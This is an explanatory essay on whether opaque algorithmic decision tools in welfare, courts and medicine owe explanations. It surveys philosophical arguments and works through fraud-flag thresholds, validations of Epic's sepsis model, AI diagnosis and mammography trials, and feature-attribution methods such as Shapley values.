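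Reliabilism is also a theory about what people may believe, while the dispute is about what they may do. Buijsman suggests that applying it to actions depends on a view of justice, familiar from John Rawls, on which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. Criminal trials are the standard example. Courts sometimes convict the innocent, but we accept trials because they usually separate the innocent from the guilty. On this view, the more accurate tool seems the obvious choice. Even the risk of discrimination need not change this. Buijsman reports an argument by Krishnan, another critic of the explainability requirement, that people can detect and correct bias by comparing a tool's results across groups, without looking inside it.

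### Which decisions need an explanation?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that people wrongly apply the principle of explicability to whoever or whatever makes a decision, when it should apply to the decision itself. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts to dance, because the need for an explanation depends on the harm that an action can do. A bank that refuses someone a loan should therefore give reasons whether it used a clerk, a checklist or a neural network.

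According to Robbins, many useful tools make no decision of this kind. Fraud-detection software locks a card after a suspicious payment until the customer confirms the purchase. Another program monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. A third program classifies photographs of moles, and a patient whose mole it flags as malignant gets a biopsy. Dermatologists find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to. Robbins would judge all three programs on performance alone.

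But for decisions that do need explaining, he is stricter than many defenders of explicability. He thinks opaque machine learning should not make them at all, and that reliability is no substitute for reasons. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asks why, pointing to the surgeon's skill does not answer the question.

Some of the examples Robbins treats as harmless can cause harm. If a mole classifier wrongly labels a mole benign, the patient goes home without a biopsy. Robbins says that the emergency-call program cannot cause harm, because the operator would have missed the same cardiac arrests without it. In a footnote, though, he mentions the worry that operators may come to assume there is no arrest unless the program reports one. Whether a decision is low-risk depends on what happens after each kind of mistake, including mistakes that lead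 to no action.

Robbins also argues that explanations are useful only to people who hardly need the tool. Suppose a bank's software reports that it rejected an applicant because she is short and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. An employee can see that these are terrible reasons and overrule the decision, but could accept it if the reason were a high ratio of debt to savings. To tell the difference, the employee must already know which considerations are acceptable, and then the bank could write them into an ordinary program. Robbins calls this a catch-22. An explanation might also reveal something new, such as a link between eye colour and a disease, but researchers could then test the link and, if it held, add it to the written rules.

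Babic and colleagues reply that one can know the right considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. They know, for example, that height is not a proper ground for refusing a loan. The objection does hold where the law already fixes both the considerations and their weights, as with an income limit for a benefit. A department that used machine learning to apply such a limit would make its decisions harder to explain and gain nothing.

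### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Babic and colleagues would rather ask for justifications of opaque tools than for explanations. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves somebody to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

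Explanation methods such as LIME are meant to provide something like a tool's motivating reasons, the ones that led it to its output, but Babic and colleagues think they fail to do so. They argue that people affected by a decision need normative reasons, the ones that justify it. Suppose Tom needs a kidney and an opaque system places him low in the queue. A list of the inputs that lowered his score would not tell him whether his place is fair. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he could expect to gain with those of other patients, and would leave out his race and religion. People would have to work out this justification themselves, because it takes moral reasoning, which Babic and colleagues do not think anyone should hand over to a machine at present.

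They conclude that we can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its results are justifiable. They still favour interpretable models for critical decisions, but doubt that simple models can always replace complex ones where the data are images or health records. They also point out that a transparent rule can be unjustifiable. If a simple and otherwise fair rule for allocating organs penalised anyone who drives a red sports car, everybody could understand it, and they would rightly stop trusting it once they did.

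*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a refused loan to distinguish explanation from justification. The bank gives the applicant a clear explanation: her income is below the threshold needed to cover the monthly instalments. She may still ask who chose the threshold and why she should accept it. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to say how it set the threshold and argue that it protects borrowers from debts they cannot repay.

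Their real case is admission to French universities. The state's earlier system often had to draw lots between equally good candidates for crowded subjects such as medicine and law, and France's highest administrative court found that this had no legal basis. In 2018 the ministry introduced Parcoursup, a platform based on the Gale–Shapley algorithm. The algorithm matches applicants to courses so that an applicant misses a course she prefers to her own only if higher-ranked applicants filled it. Officials can explain the algorithm and argue that it is lawful. Rejected applicants mostly dispute neither point, but they believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. About 23,000 people a year appeal to the regional authorities, and many who ask a university for its reasons get a standard reply.

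The applicants also lack explanations, because admission criteria vary between universities and some departments rank candidates with local algorithms while others rank them by hand. But publishing all the criteria would not answer a student who thinks they are unjust.

The two groups of philosophers use "justification" slightly differently. For Babic and colleagues, a justification is only as good as the reasons in it. Tajouri and colleagues think it aims at reasons the recipient can accept, but people sometimes accept bad reasons. As an example of this danger, Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, which sounds responsible but may hide a wish to exclude poorer applicants or those from ethnic minorities. An applicant cannot tell whether it does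 without learning something about how the rule came about and what effects it has.

A version of this problem also affects the kidney queue. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 patients. The first fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The other fifty, including Tom in 57th place, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but Babic and colleagues consider whether it might be acceptable if it came from a fair lottery. A fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first only about once in 10^29 draws, which practically rules out that explanation in this extreme case.

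If the imbalance were milder, no one could tell from the list alone whether it came from a lottery, a sound medical criterion, or a tool that had inferred race from postcodes. Whether Tom's place is justified depends on which it was, so the person who justifies the queue needs some explanation, though perhaps only of the system as a whole. Babic and colleagues come close to saying this about a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first and refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. They think the policy may be justifiable if the white patients really were sicker, but may not be if the doctors' measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. Investigators could find out which is true by comparing the measure with later diagnoses, without examining how any model works.

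### What officials owe to the people they govern

The philosophers David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they make decisions about, and that using an opaque system can violate those duties. The benefits officer might violate them by suspending payments because of an unexplained flag. Even if the decision is right, the officer has not weighed any relevant facts about the claimant. A supporter of London could answer that most people would rather have a correct decision than a wrong one made with more consideration. That answer is fair for a patient with cancer, but less persuasive for a claimant who has to live under the department's rules for years.

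Buijsman describes a related argument by Vredenburgh that people need explanations to protect their own interests, by planning ahead and getting mistakes corrected. For example, a claimant who knows that a shared address can trigger a flag can send a letter from the hostel with the claim. Knowing only that the department's model is accurate would not help the claimant plan ahead or get a mistake corrected.

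Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the political community rather than the individual. He thinks that those who hold power over other people must use it for a good purpose, follow proper procedures, and have the right to hold it. In a democracy that right comes from the citizens, who cannot give it, check it or take it back if they cannot find out how officials use their power.

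Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret system that keeps no record of its choices. A stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish that you did not drop. The stranger really is one of the hundred, but neither of you can show it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed, because authority that nobody can verify gives nobody a reason to obey. In a real case, Australia's automated Robodebt scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. Citizens could not see that the government had been averaging people's incomes in a way it had no right to until a lawsuit revealed the scheme's rule.

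He also thinks that officials must decide for the right reasons. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope might, by luck, do very well, but a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are good governs her own life more fully. Officials act in the citizens' name, so a community whose officials follow outputs that nobody can understand is, to that extent, in the position of the horoscope reader.

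Lazar asks that the government be able to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen about its decision systems. It does not have to routinely explain each case, or to give a detailed account of how a complex model works. It should be able to show which rules a system applies, what data the developers used, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and who had the authority to make the choices built into the system. The demand for right reasons goes further and calls for models that show, where possible, how much each factor contributed.

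Lazar argues that justifications can't replace explanations, because they show only whether power served a good end. For example, an official might correctly demand repayment of a debt without having the authority to pursue it. One can justify the result and still object to how it came about. Lazar adds that citizens may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified and the official therefore has no honest justification to offer.

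### When an accurate tool makes decisions worse

Buijsman agrees with London that tools should be judged by whether they lead to better results, but he argues that accuracy alone won't ensure this. High-stakes tools usually advise a person, so the quality of that person's decision matters most. People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine did no better with a tool that was right 86% of the time, largely because they stuck to their own answers.

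Opacity also makes mistakes harder to correct. A claimant may agree with every fact in the file but object to the conclusion the department drew from it. Without knowing how the facts led to the suspension, the claimant cannot challenge the reasoning. Similarly, a developer who does not know what caused an error may struggle to prevent the next one. Anyone could guess why Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, but many errors have less obvious causes.

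*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and a tool can't help patients if doctors won't use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even explanations that only approximate a model can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and tools and help doctors justify their decisions. This second claim contradicts Babic and colleagues, and experiments on users will have to settle the disagreement.

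Buijsman admits that if an opaque tool leads to better final decisions despite all these problems, people who care only about results have no reason to reject it. He therefore recommends changing what the tool does. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests without predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor then decides from test results that any doctor can explain. A health insurer lets its software approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing the software's output. Customers rarely want reasons for an approval, and anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person to explain why.

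Blackman reviews the medical debate and reaches the compatible conclusion that there is a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against every medical tool that nobody can explain. Britain's benefits department uses a design much like the insurer's. It hides its model's flags from officers, but this means the officers cannot tell claimants why the department picked them.

### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

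Judges and doctors cannot fully explain how they reach their decisions either. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. A hospital that accepts a consultant's hunch but rejects a more accurate program for being opaque seems to apply a double standard.

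Babic and colleagues find support for this in the courts, which already accept a good justification in place of a true account of the judge's mind. An American appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial judge found them and checks the judge's stated reasons for legal errors. It does not investigate, for example, whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Only extreme evidence, such as proof of a bribe, would make the judge's real motive relevant.

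Lazar replies that people who want an official decision explained want to know what procedure the official followed, what evidence and rationale the official gave, whether similar cases were treated alike, and who authorised the decision. Such an explanation has never had to reveal the official's private thoughts, so a judge can give one without much self-knowledge, and a department can answer most of the same questions about a tool. This largely removes the double standard, but it means that a well-documented opaque tool could meet much of the requirement for explanation.

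The hard part is the rationale in the individual case. Suppose a judge gives a man a longer sentence because he made threats in custody. That may not be the judge's real motive, but the judge is committed to it as a reason, so the sentence loses its support if the defence proves that the man made no threats. Suppose instead that an opaque tool rated the man high-risk and an official later cited the threats to justify the rating. Disproving them would not change the rating. Buijsman similarly argues that ordinary explanations are imperfect but still give other people something to judge.

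Tools are easier to examine than people in some ways. An auditor can run the same file through a tool a thousand times, changing one entry each time, which nobody can do with a judge. Lazar recommends such tests for discrimination, though he warns that changing the entry for race will not expose a tool that has inferred race from other data. Tools also deserve more scrutiny than people because they can affect more cases. A prejudiced judge affects one courtroom, but when the company behind COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, chooses one definition of fairness over another, the choice can affect defendants in dozens of jurisdictions. A stricter requirement for a tool with that much more reach need not be a double standard.

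### A diagnosis, a sentence and a kidney

Lazar accepts that the comparison with medicines works in medicine, because researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients often have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A tool that detects cancer can share all these advantages. A biopsy will often show whether the tool was right, so a hospital can reasonably use it without an explanation if its record is good. But the hospital has to check the negative results too. If it takes biopsies only from the moles that the tool flags, it won't find out how many cancers the tool missed.

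A criminal court is much less able to check a tool's predictions. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a tool predicts a new offence, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released. Even if every prediction were correct, the court would still need to know what the score depends on before deciding whether to give it any weight. Suppose two men committed the same crime with the same degree of fault, but one scores higher because he lives in a district with many arrests. His score may be accurate, but his address is not a reason to punish him more.

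People disagree about who should get a scarce kidney. Suppose one patient would gain twenty years from a transplant and can safely wait, while another would gain eight and will die within months without one. Accurate predictions of all this would not settle who should come first, and neither would an explanation of the model that made them. Babic and colleagues say that somebody has to choose between need and benefit and defend the choice to the patients who lose by it. It makes sense to ask whether the tool is reliable only after that, because until then it has no criterion to follow.

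A flagged benefits claim is like the diagnosis in that an officer can often find out whether the claimant was honest by checking documents or making a call. But the department wants to save money and the claimant wants to be paid, so the claimant has less reason to trust the department than a patient has to trust a doctor. A good record may be enough to justify using an opaque model to select which files an officer opens, if the department also checks whose files are selected. But to stop the payment, the officer needs reasons that the claimant can dispute.

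## How well must a tool perform before an official may rely on it?

A fraud tool can flag an honest claim or miss a fraudulent one, and a single accuracy figure hides which mistake it tends to make. If 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time and finds no fraud at all. More specific measures avoid this problem:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags.
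- **Specificity** is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent.
- **Calibration** is how well a tool's probabilities match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70 in every 100 claims that it rates 70% likely to be fraudulent turn out to be so.

An officer reviewing a flagged claim mostly needs to know the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are actually fraudulent. This depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, or how common fraud is among all the claims.

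### One tool in two departments

Suppose two departments each run 10,000 claims through the same fraud-detection tool, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Fraud makes up 1% of claims in Department A and 20% in Department B.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 990 | 800 |
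| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 69% |

When a tool with these scores flags a claim in Department A, it is right about one time in twelve, because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one and the tool wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones. It is easy to misread the scores as meaning that a flag is right nine times in ten.

The same tool is much better at finding claims that Department A can safely pay. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged claims are fraudulent. The department could therefore copy the health insurer that lets software approve simple claims and leaves the rest to its employees.

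### When is a flag enough to act on?

Whether 69% is good enough depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive (suspending an honest claimant's payments) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (paying a fraudulent claim). If the officer suspends, the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the officer pays, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Suspending is the better choice when paying has the higher expected cost:

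p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold for acting:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the chance of fraud must be at least 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, to justify suspending a claim. Department B's flags are correct only 69% of the time. Suspending all 2,600 flagged claims would stop 1,800 frauds but wrong 800 honest people, which is as bad as missing 3,200 frauds. Suspending nobody would be better, because the department would miss only 1,800.

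The officer can also look for more evidence. After a flag in Department B, the odds of fraud are 9 to 4, and the 80% threshold corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. To reach it, the officer needs evidence that is about 1.8 times as likely to appear if the claim is fraudulent as if it is honest. In Department A, where the odds are 1 to 11, the evidence would have to be 44 times as likely. A vague answer on the telephone might be enough in Department B but would be far too weak in Department A. The evidence also has to be new. If the tool already used a shared address, the officer can't count it again.

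A flag must be much more reliable to justify a suspension than to justify a check. Checking every flagged file in Department A is worthwhile if missing a fraud is more than eleven times as bad as a needless check.

### How the standard changes with the context

The costs and the base rate together determine how good a tool has to be. Suppose both departments want to catch 90% of fraud and want 80% of flags to be correct. In Department A, the tool could wrongly flag only 22 of the 9,900 honest claims, which requires a specificity of about 99.8%. In Department B, it could wrongly flag 450 of the 8,000 honest claims, so a specificity of about 94.4% would be enough.

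The costs can change as well. If Department B made hardship payments at once and settled appeals within days, a wrongful suspension might be only twice as bad as a missed fraud. The threshold would then be 67%, and the 69% flag would meet it with no improvement to the tool. In criminal courts, the costs of the two errors are much further apart. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91%.

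Whoever decides when a tool flags a claim is judging how bad a missed fraud is compared with a wrong flag, perhaps without noticing. If a developer sets the tool to flag every claim with a fraud probability above 20%, that makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least four times as bad as a wrong flag. Individual officers should not make this judgment, since a claimant's ability to pay rent would then depend on which officer handled the file. The department has the authority to make it, but it keeps the savings and does not face eviction, so it has a reason to underestimate the harm to claimants. How to treat claimants is a political choice, and people who answer to the public should make it after hearing from claimants whose payments the department wrongly stopped. In medicine, by contrast, patients can often weigh the risks to themselves.

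Some people will object to the whole calculation because they think no number of prevented frauds can make up for cutting off an honest family. A department can respect that view with a separate rule, such as never suspending a payment before hearing from the claimant, however high the probability of fraud.

The officer must also apply the threshold to a single claim, but 69% is an average over all flagged claims, some of which may be 95% likely to be fraudulent and others 40%. A well-calibrated probability for each claim would let the officer tell them apart, but many tools give a score that only looks like a probability. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, and found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

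Dutta and colleagues also used decision-curve analysis, which helps when people disagree about exactly how harmful each kind of error is. It counts a tool's correct alerts, weights the false ones by how harmful they are, subtracts them, and repeats the calculation for a range of weights. A hospital can then see for which weights the tool does better than treating everybody or nobody.

### The Epic sepsis model

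The model that Dutta and colleagues tested comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

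*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of only 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that at an alert threshold of 6, the sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%.

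The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the results differed so much. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are unreliable, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. It had therefore built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

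If missing a case of sepsis is nine times as bad as examining a patient needlessly, an examination is justified when the chance of sepsis is above 10%. Even a positive predictive value of 12% is therefore high enough to justify acting on the average alert. The more serious problem is that the model missed two-thirds of the cases while raising an alert for nearly one patient in five. Each false alert also does more harm as the number of alerts grows, because busy nurses may start to ignore them all.

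Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had or developed sepsis, about twice the share for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

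The four health systems also show why a standard should not rest on AUROC alone. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, and 26% of its alerts were correct. The model ranked patients better in Cleveland, but sepsis was less than a third as common there.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score that early without one. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have added nothing, but a hospital that planned to rely on the model for all its sepsis cases would need to know they were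 excluded.

### Testing the tool where people will use it

Local validation means testing a tool on the deployer's own cases before anyone relies on it. In the four health systems, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. If the health system that needed 14 had used 37 as its threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and the reverse mistake would have given staff far more alerts. The first version's performance also varied a lot between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

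Dutta and colleagues ran a silent test. For almost six months, the new model scored patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Showing alerts to clinicians can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the usual research definition of sepsis counts a patient only if a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both, it may be counted as correct. DWP's practice of hiding fraud flags from its officers guards against the same problem. The four health systems could not run a silent test because they already depended on sepsis alerts, though the researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the systems started using the new model.

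A performance standard has to define the outcome as well as set the required figure. The silent test compared the same scores from 198,494 visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition based on American hospitals' quality reporting, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. A benefits department would face the same difficulty, since "fraud" could mean a refused payment, a false statement that the claimant admits, or a conviction.

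A tool can also perform well overall but worse on the cases that matter most. Under the research definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 overall to 0.75 for patients who came through the emergency department and stayed in hospital. Most of the visits in the study were by people who went home the same day, and it is much easier to tell a seriously ill patient from someone with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient. A doctor on a ward should therefore ask for the figure for admitted patients.

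The audits by race were more reassuring. The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients in the silent test, and Wong and colleagues found no group in the four health systems for which the model did markedly worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. But some groups have too few sepsis cases to test. Only one of the 1,397 women admitted from obstetric care in the silent test had sepsis, so the AUROC for that group is almost no guide to how the model would perform on the next such patient.

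A standard for subgroups also has to specify which measure should be equal. Suppose Departments A and B are two groups of claimants in the same town. The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, which seems fair, but eleven in twelve flagged people are honest in one group and fewer than one in three in the other. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool like this one cannot equalise sensitivity, specificity and the share of flagged people who are honest, so somebody has to decide which inequality is worse.

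A tool that passes all these tests can still become unreliable later if the cases change or people change how they record them, which is called drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. In about six weeks, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%, so staff had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

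Fraud tools face an extra source of drift because people who commit fraud can learn what sets off a flag and avoid it. A change in the base rate alone can also make flags less reliable. If fraud in Department B fell from 20% to 1%, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 69% to 8% with no change in the software. The deployer therefore needs to keep measuring performance and to decide in advance what result would make it switch the tool off.

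### Better than what?

The cost threshold is a fixed figure that a tool must reach. A deployer can also compare the tool, or an official using the tool, with an official working alone or with current practice, which may involve several people and other equipment. The choice of baseline can change the verdict.

Suppose Department B's officers, without any tool, are right in only half of their suspensions. A tool that is right 69% of the time would be an improvement, but it would still fall short of the 80% threshold. The department should conclude that neither an officer's first impression nor a flag is enough to suspend a payment. If it only asked whether the tool was better than its officers, it could wrongly conclude that a flag was enough.

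Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with doctors working alone. The system uses several AI agents that question one another as they work through a case. It starts with a short description of a patient, requests more information, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports the results, which appeared in *Science* that October. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

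This is a large advantage on a demanding task. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) also reports a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. But the size of Microsoft's lead depends on the baseline. The physicians scored only 22% on the difficult cases when they worked without reference materials. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases, but none took part. It adds that GPT-5, the general-purpose model inside the system, scored 78.9% by itself. A hospital that already had GPT-5 would therefore gain about four percentage points from the rest of Microsoft's system, rather than 47.

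According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the emergency cases were also selected from patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. When a file did not contain the answer to a question, a program could make one up. The study therefore shows that the system can investigate a written case better than a generalist, but it does not show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person or whether patients would recover sooner. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a hospital in Boston.

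Researchers in Sweden tested a tool together with its users, with current practice as the baseline. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them find suspicious areas.

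The researchers looked mainly at interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They decided in advance that screening with the software would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Allowing for chance, the true rate with the software could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The software therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

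Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had less work with the software. By these figures, roughly 30% of the women called back in the software group had cancer. That is far below the 69% that was not enough to suspend a benefit, but a woman who is called back gets more tests, and doctors don't treat her for cancer until it is confirmed.

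Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports a result for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. Screening found 71.1% of their cancers with the software and 60% without it. Even with the software, screening was less sensitive for these women than for others. The software would therefore fail a rule requiring equal performance for everyone, but it would pass a rule against making any group worse off. The second rule seems better here, since going back to the old method would leave more cancers undetected and help nobody.

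### When the tool is better than its user

If a tool is more accurate than the official, leaving the final decision to the official can make results worse. Suppose a tool is right in 83 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrules it in 20 of the 100. If the tool was right in 12 of those 20 and the doctor is right in 6, the final decisions are right in only 77 cases. A doctor who is less accurate than the tool overall can still improve the results, but only by being right more often than the tool in the cases where they overrule it. This can happen if, for example, the patient mentions a medicine that is missing from the file.

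Human review can raise or lower accuracy, so a standard for such a tool should cover the final decisions. The deployer should record each override and later check whether the official or the tool was right. It should also compare the accuracy of officials using the tool with that of the tool alone. The Swedish trial found that radiologists with the software did at least as well as two radiologists without it, but it did not test the software alone, so it does not show whether the software would have done better or worse. If officials lower accuracy, the deployer should limit overrides to the kinds of case where overrides improve it. The deployer may still need an official to hear the decision subject and answer for the result, but it should not present that as a check on accuracy.

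A tool can perform better than its user and still not be good enough for every purpose. An 83% chance that a diagnosis is right may justify starting a safe antibiotic, but not removing an organ when another test could settle the question. How sure a doctor must be still depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A doctor who can't be that sure even with the tool's help should look for more evidence or choose a treatment that does less harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

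The comparison can also count against a deployer that refuses to use a tool. In the Swedish trial, screening with the software found between one and two more cancers per 1,000 women. Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, as with all screening, and the trial did not show a clear fall in interval cancers. But a clinic that preferred the old method would need a better reason than its radiologists' confidence in their own judgment.

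A single doctor sees too few cases to learn when to overrule the tool, and may remember successful overrides better than failed ones. The hospital can pool the records of all its doctors, identify the kinds of patients for whom the tool performs badly, and warn doctors before they see another such patient.

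## What can explanation methods reveal, and how accurate are they?

An officer who stops a payment needs reasons that the claimant can dispute, and may look for them in an explanation of why the tool flagged the case. Some models need no separate explanation because their users can do the whole calculation themselves. With an opaque model, a second program has to identify afterwards which factors affected the result, and it can be wrong.

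### A score that the user can add up

Suppose a benefits department scores claims with a short list of points. A bank account less than a month old adds 2 points, an address shared with four other claims adds 3, and a telephone number from an earlier fraud adds 4. The department flags any claim with 5 points or more. A claimant with a new account and a shared address scores 5. An officer who finds out that the address is a hostel can subtract 3 points and see that the remaining 2 would not have led to a flag.

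Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, call this ability to follow a model step by step "simulatability". Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a law school that divides an applicant's admission test score by 100 and college grade average by 2, adds the results, and admits anyone whose total is above 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and an average of 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. A rejected applicant can work out exactly what scores would have been enough.

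2HELPS2B is a real points score of this kind. It predicts seizure risk as accurately as the best models do, according to seminar slides from appliedAI, a German AI organisation.

A list of points accounts exactly for the score, but it doesn't show that the points are right. The list also has to be short to be useful. Babic and Cohen note that a rule with 10,000 inputs wouldn't help an applicant who wanted to plan ahead, however simple each step was.

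### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is a common way to explain one output of an opaque model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. An attribution program takes the model, the case and a point of comparison, such as an average claimant. It returns a number for how much each input contributed to the difference between the case's score and the comparison score.

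SHAP, one of the best-known programs of this kind, uses Shapley values, which come from a branch of game theory about how to share out what a group achieves together. Let A be a new bank account and B a shared address. Suppose the model gives a score of 10 to a claim with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. A claim with both features therefore scores 50 more than a claim with neither. How much of that rise belongs to A depends on whether A comes before or after B, so the method takes the average of both orders:

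| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 and B gets 20, which add up to the rise of 50. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so programs often estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly.

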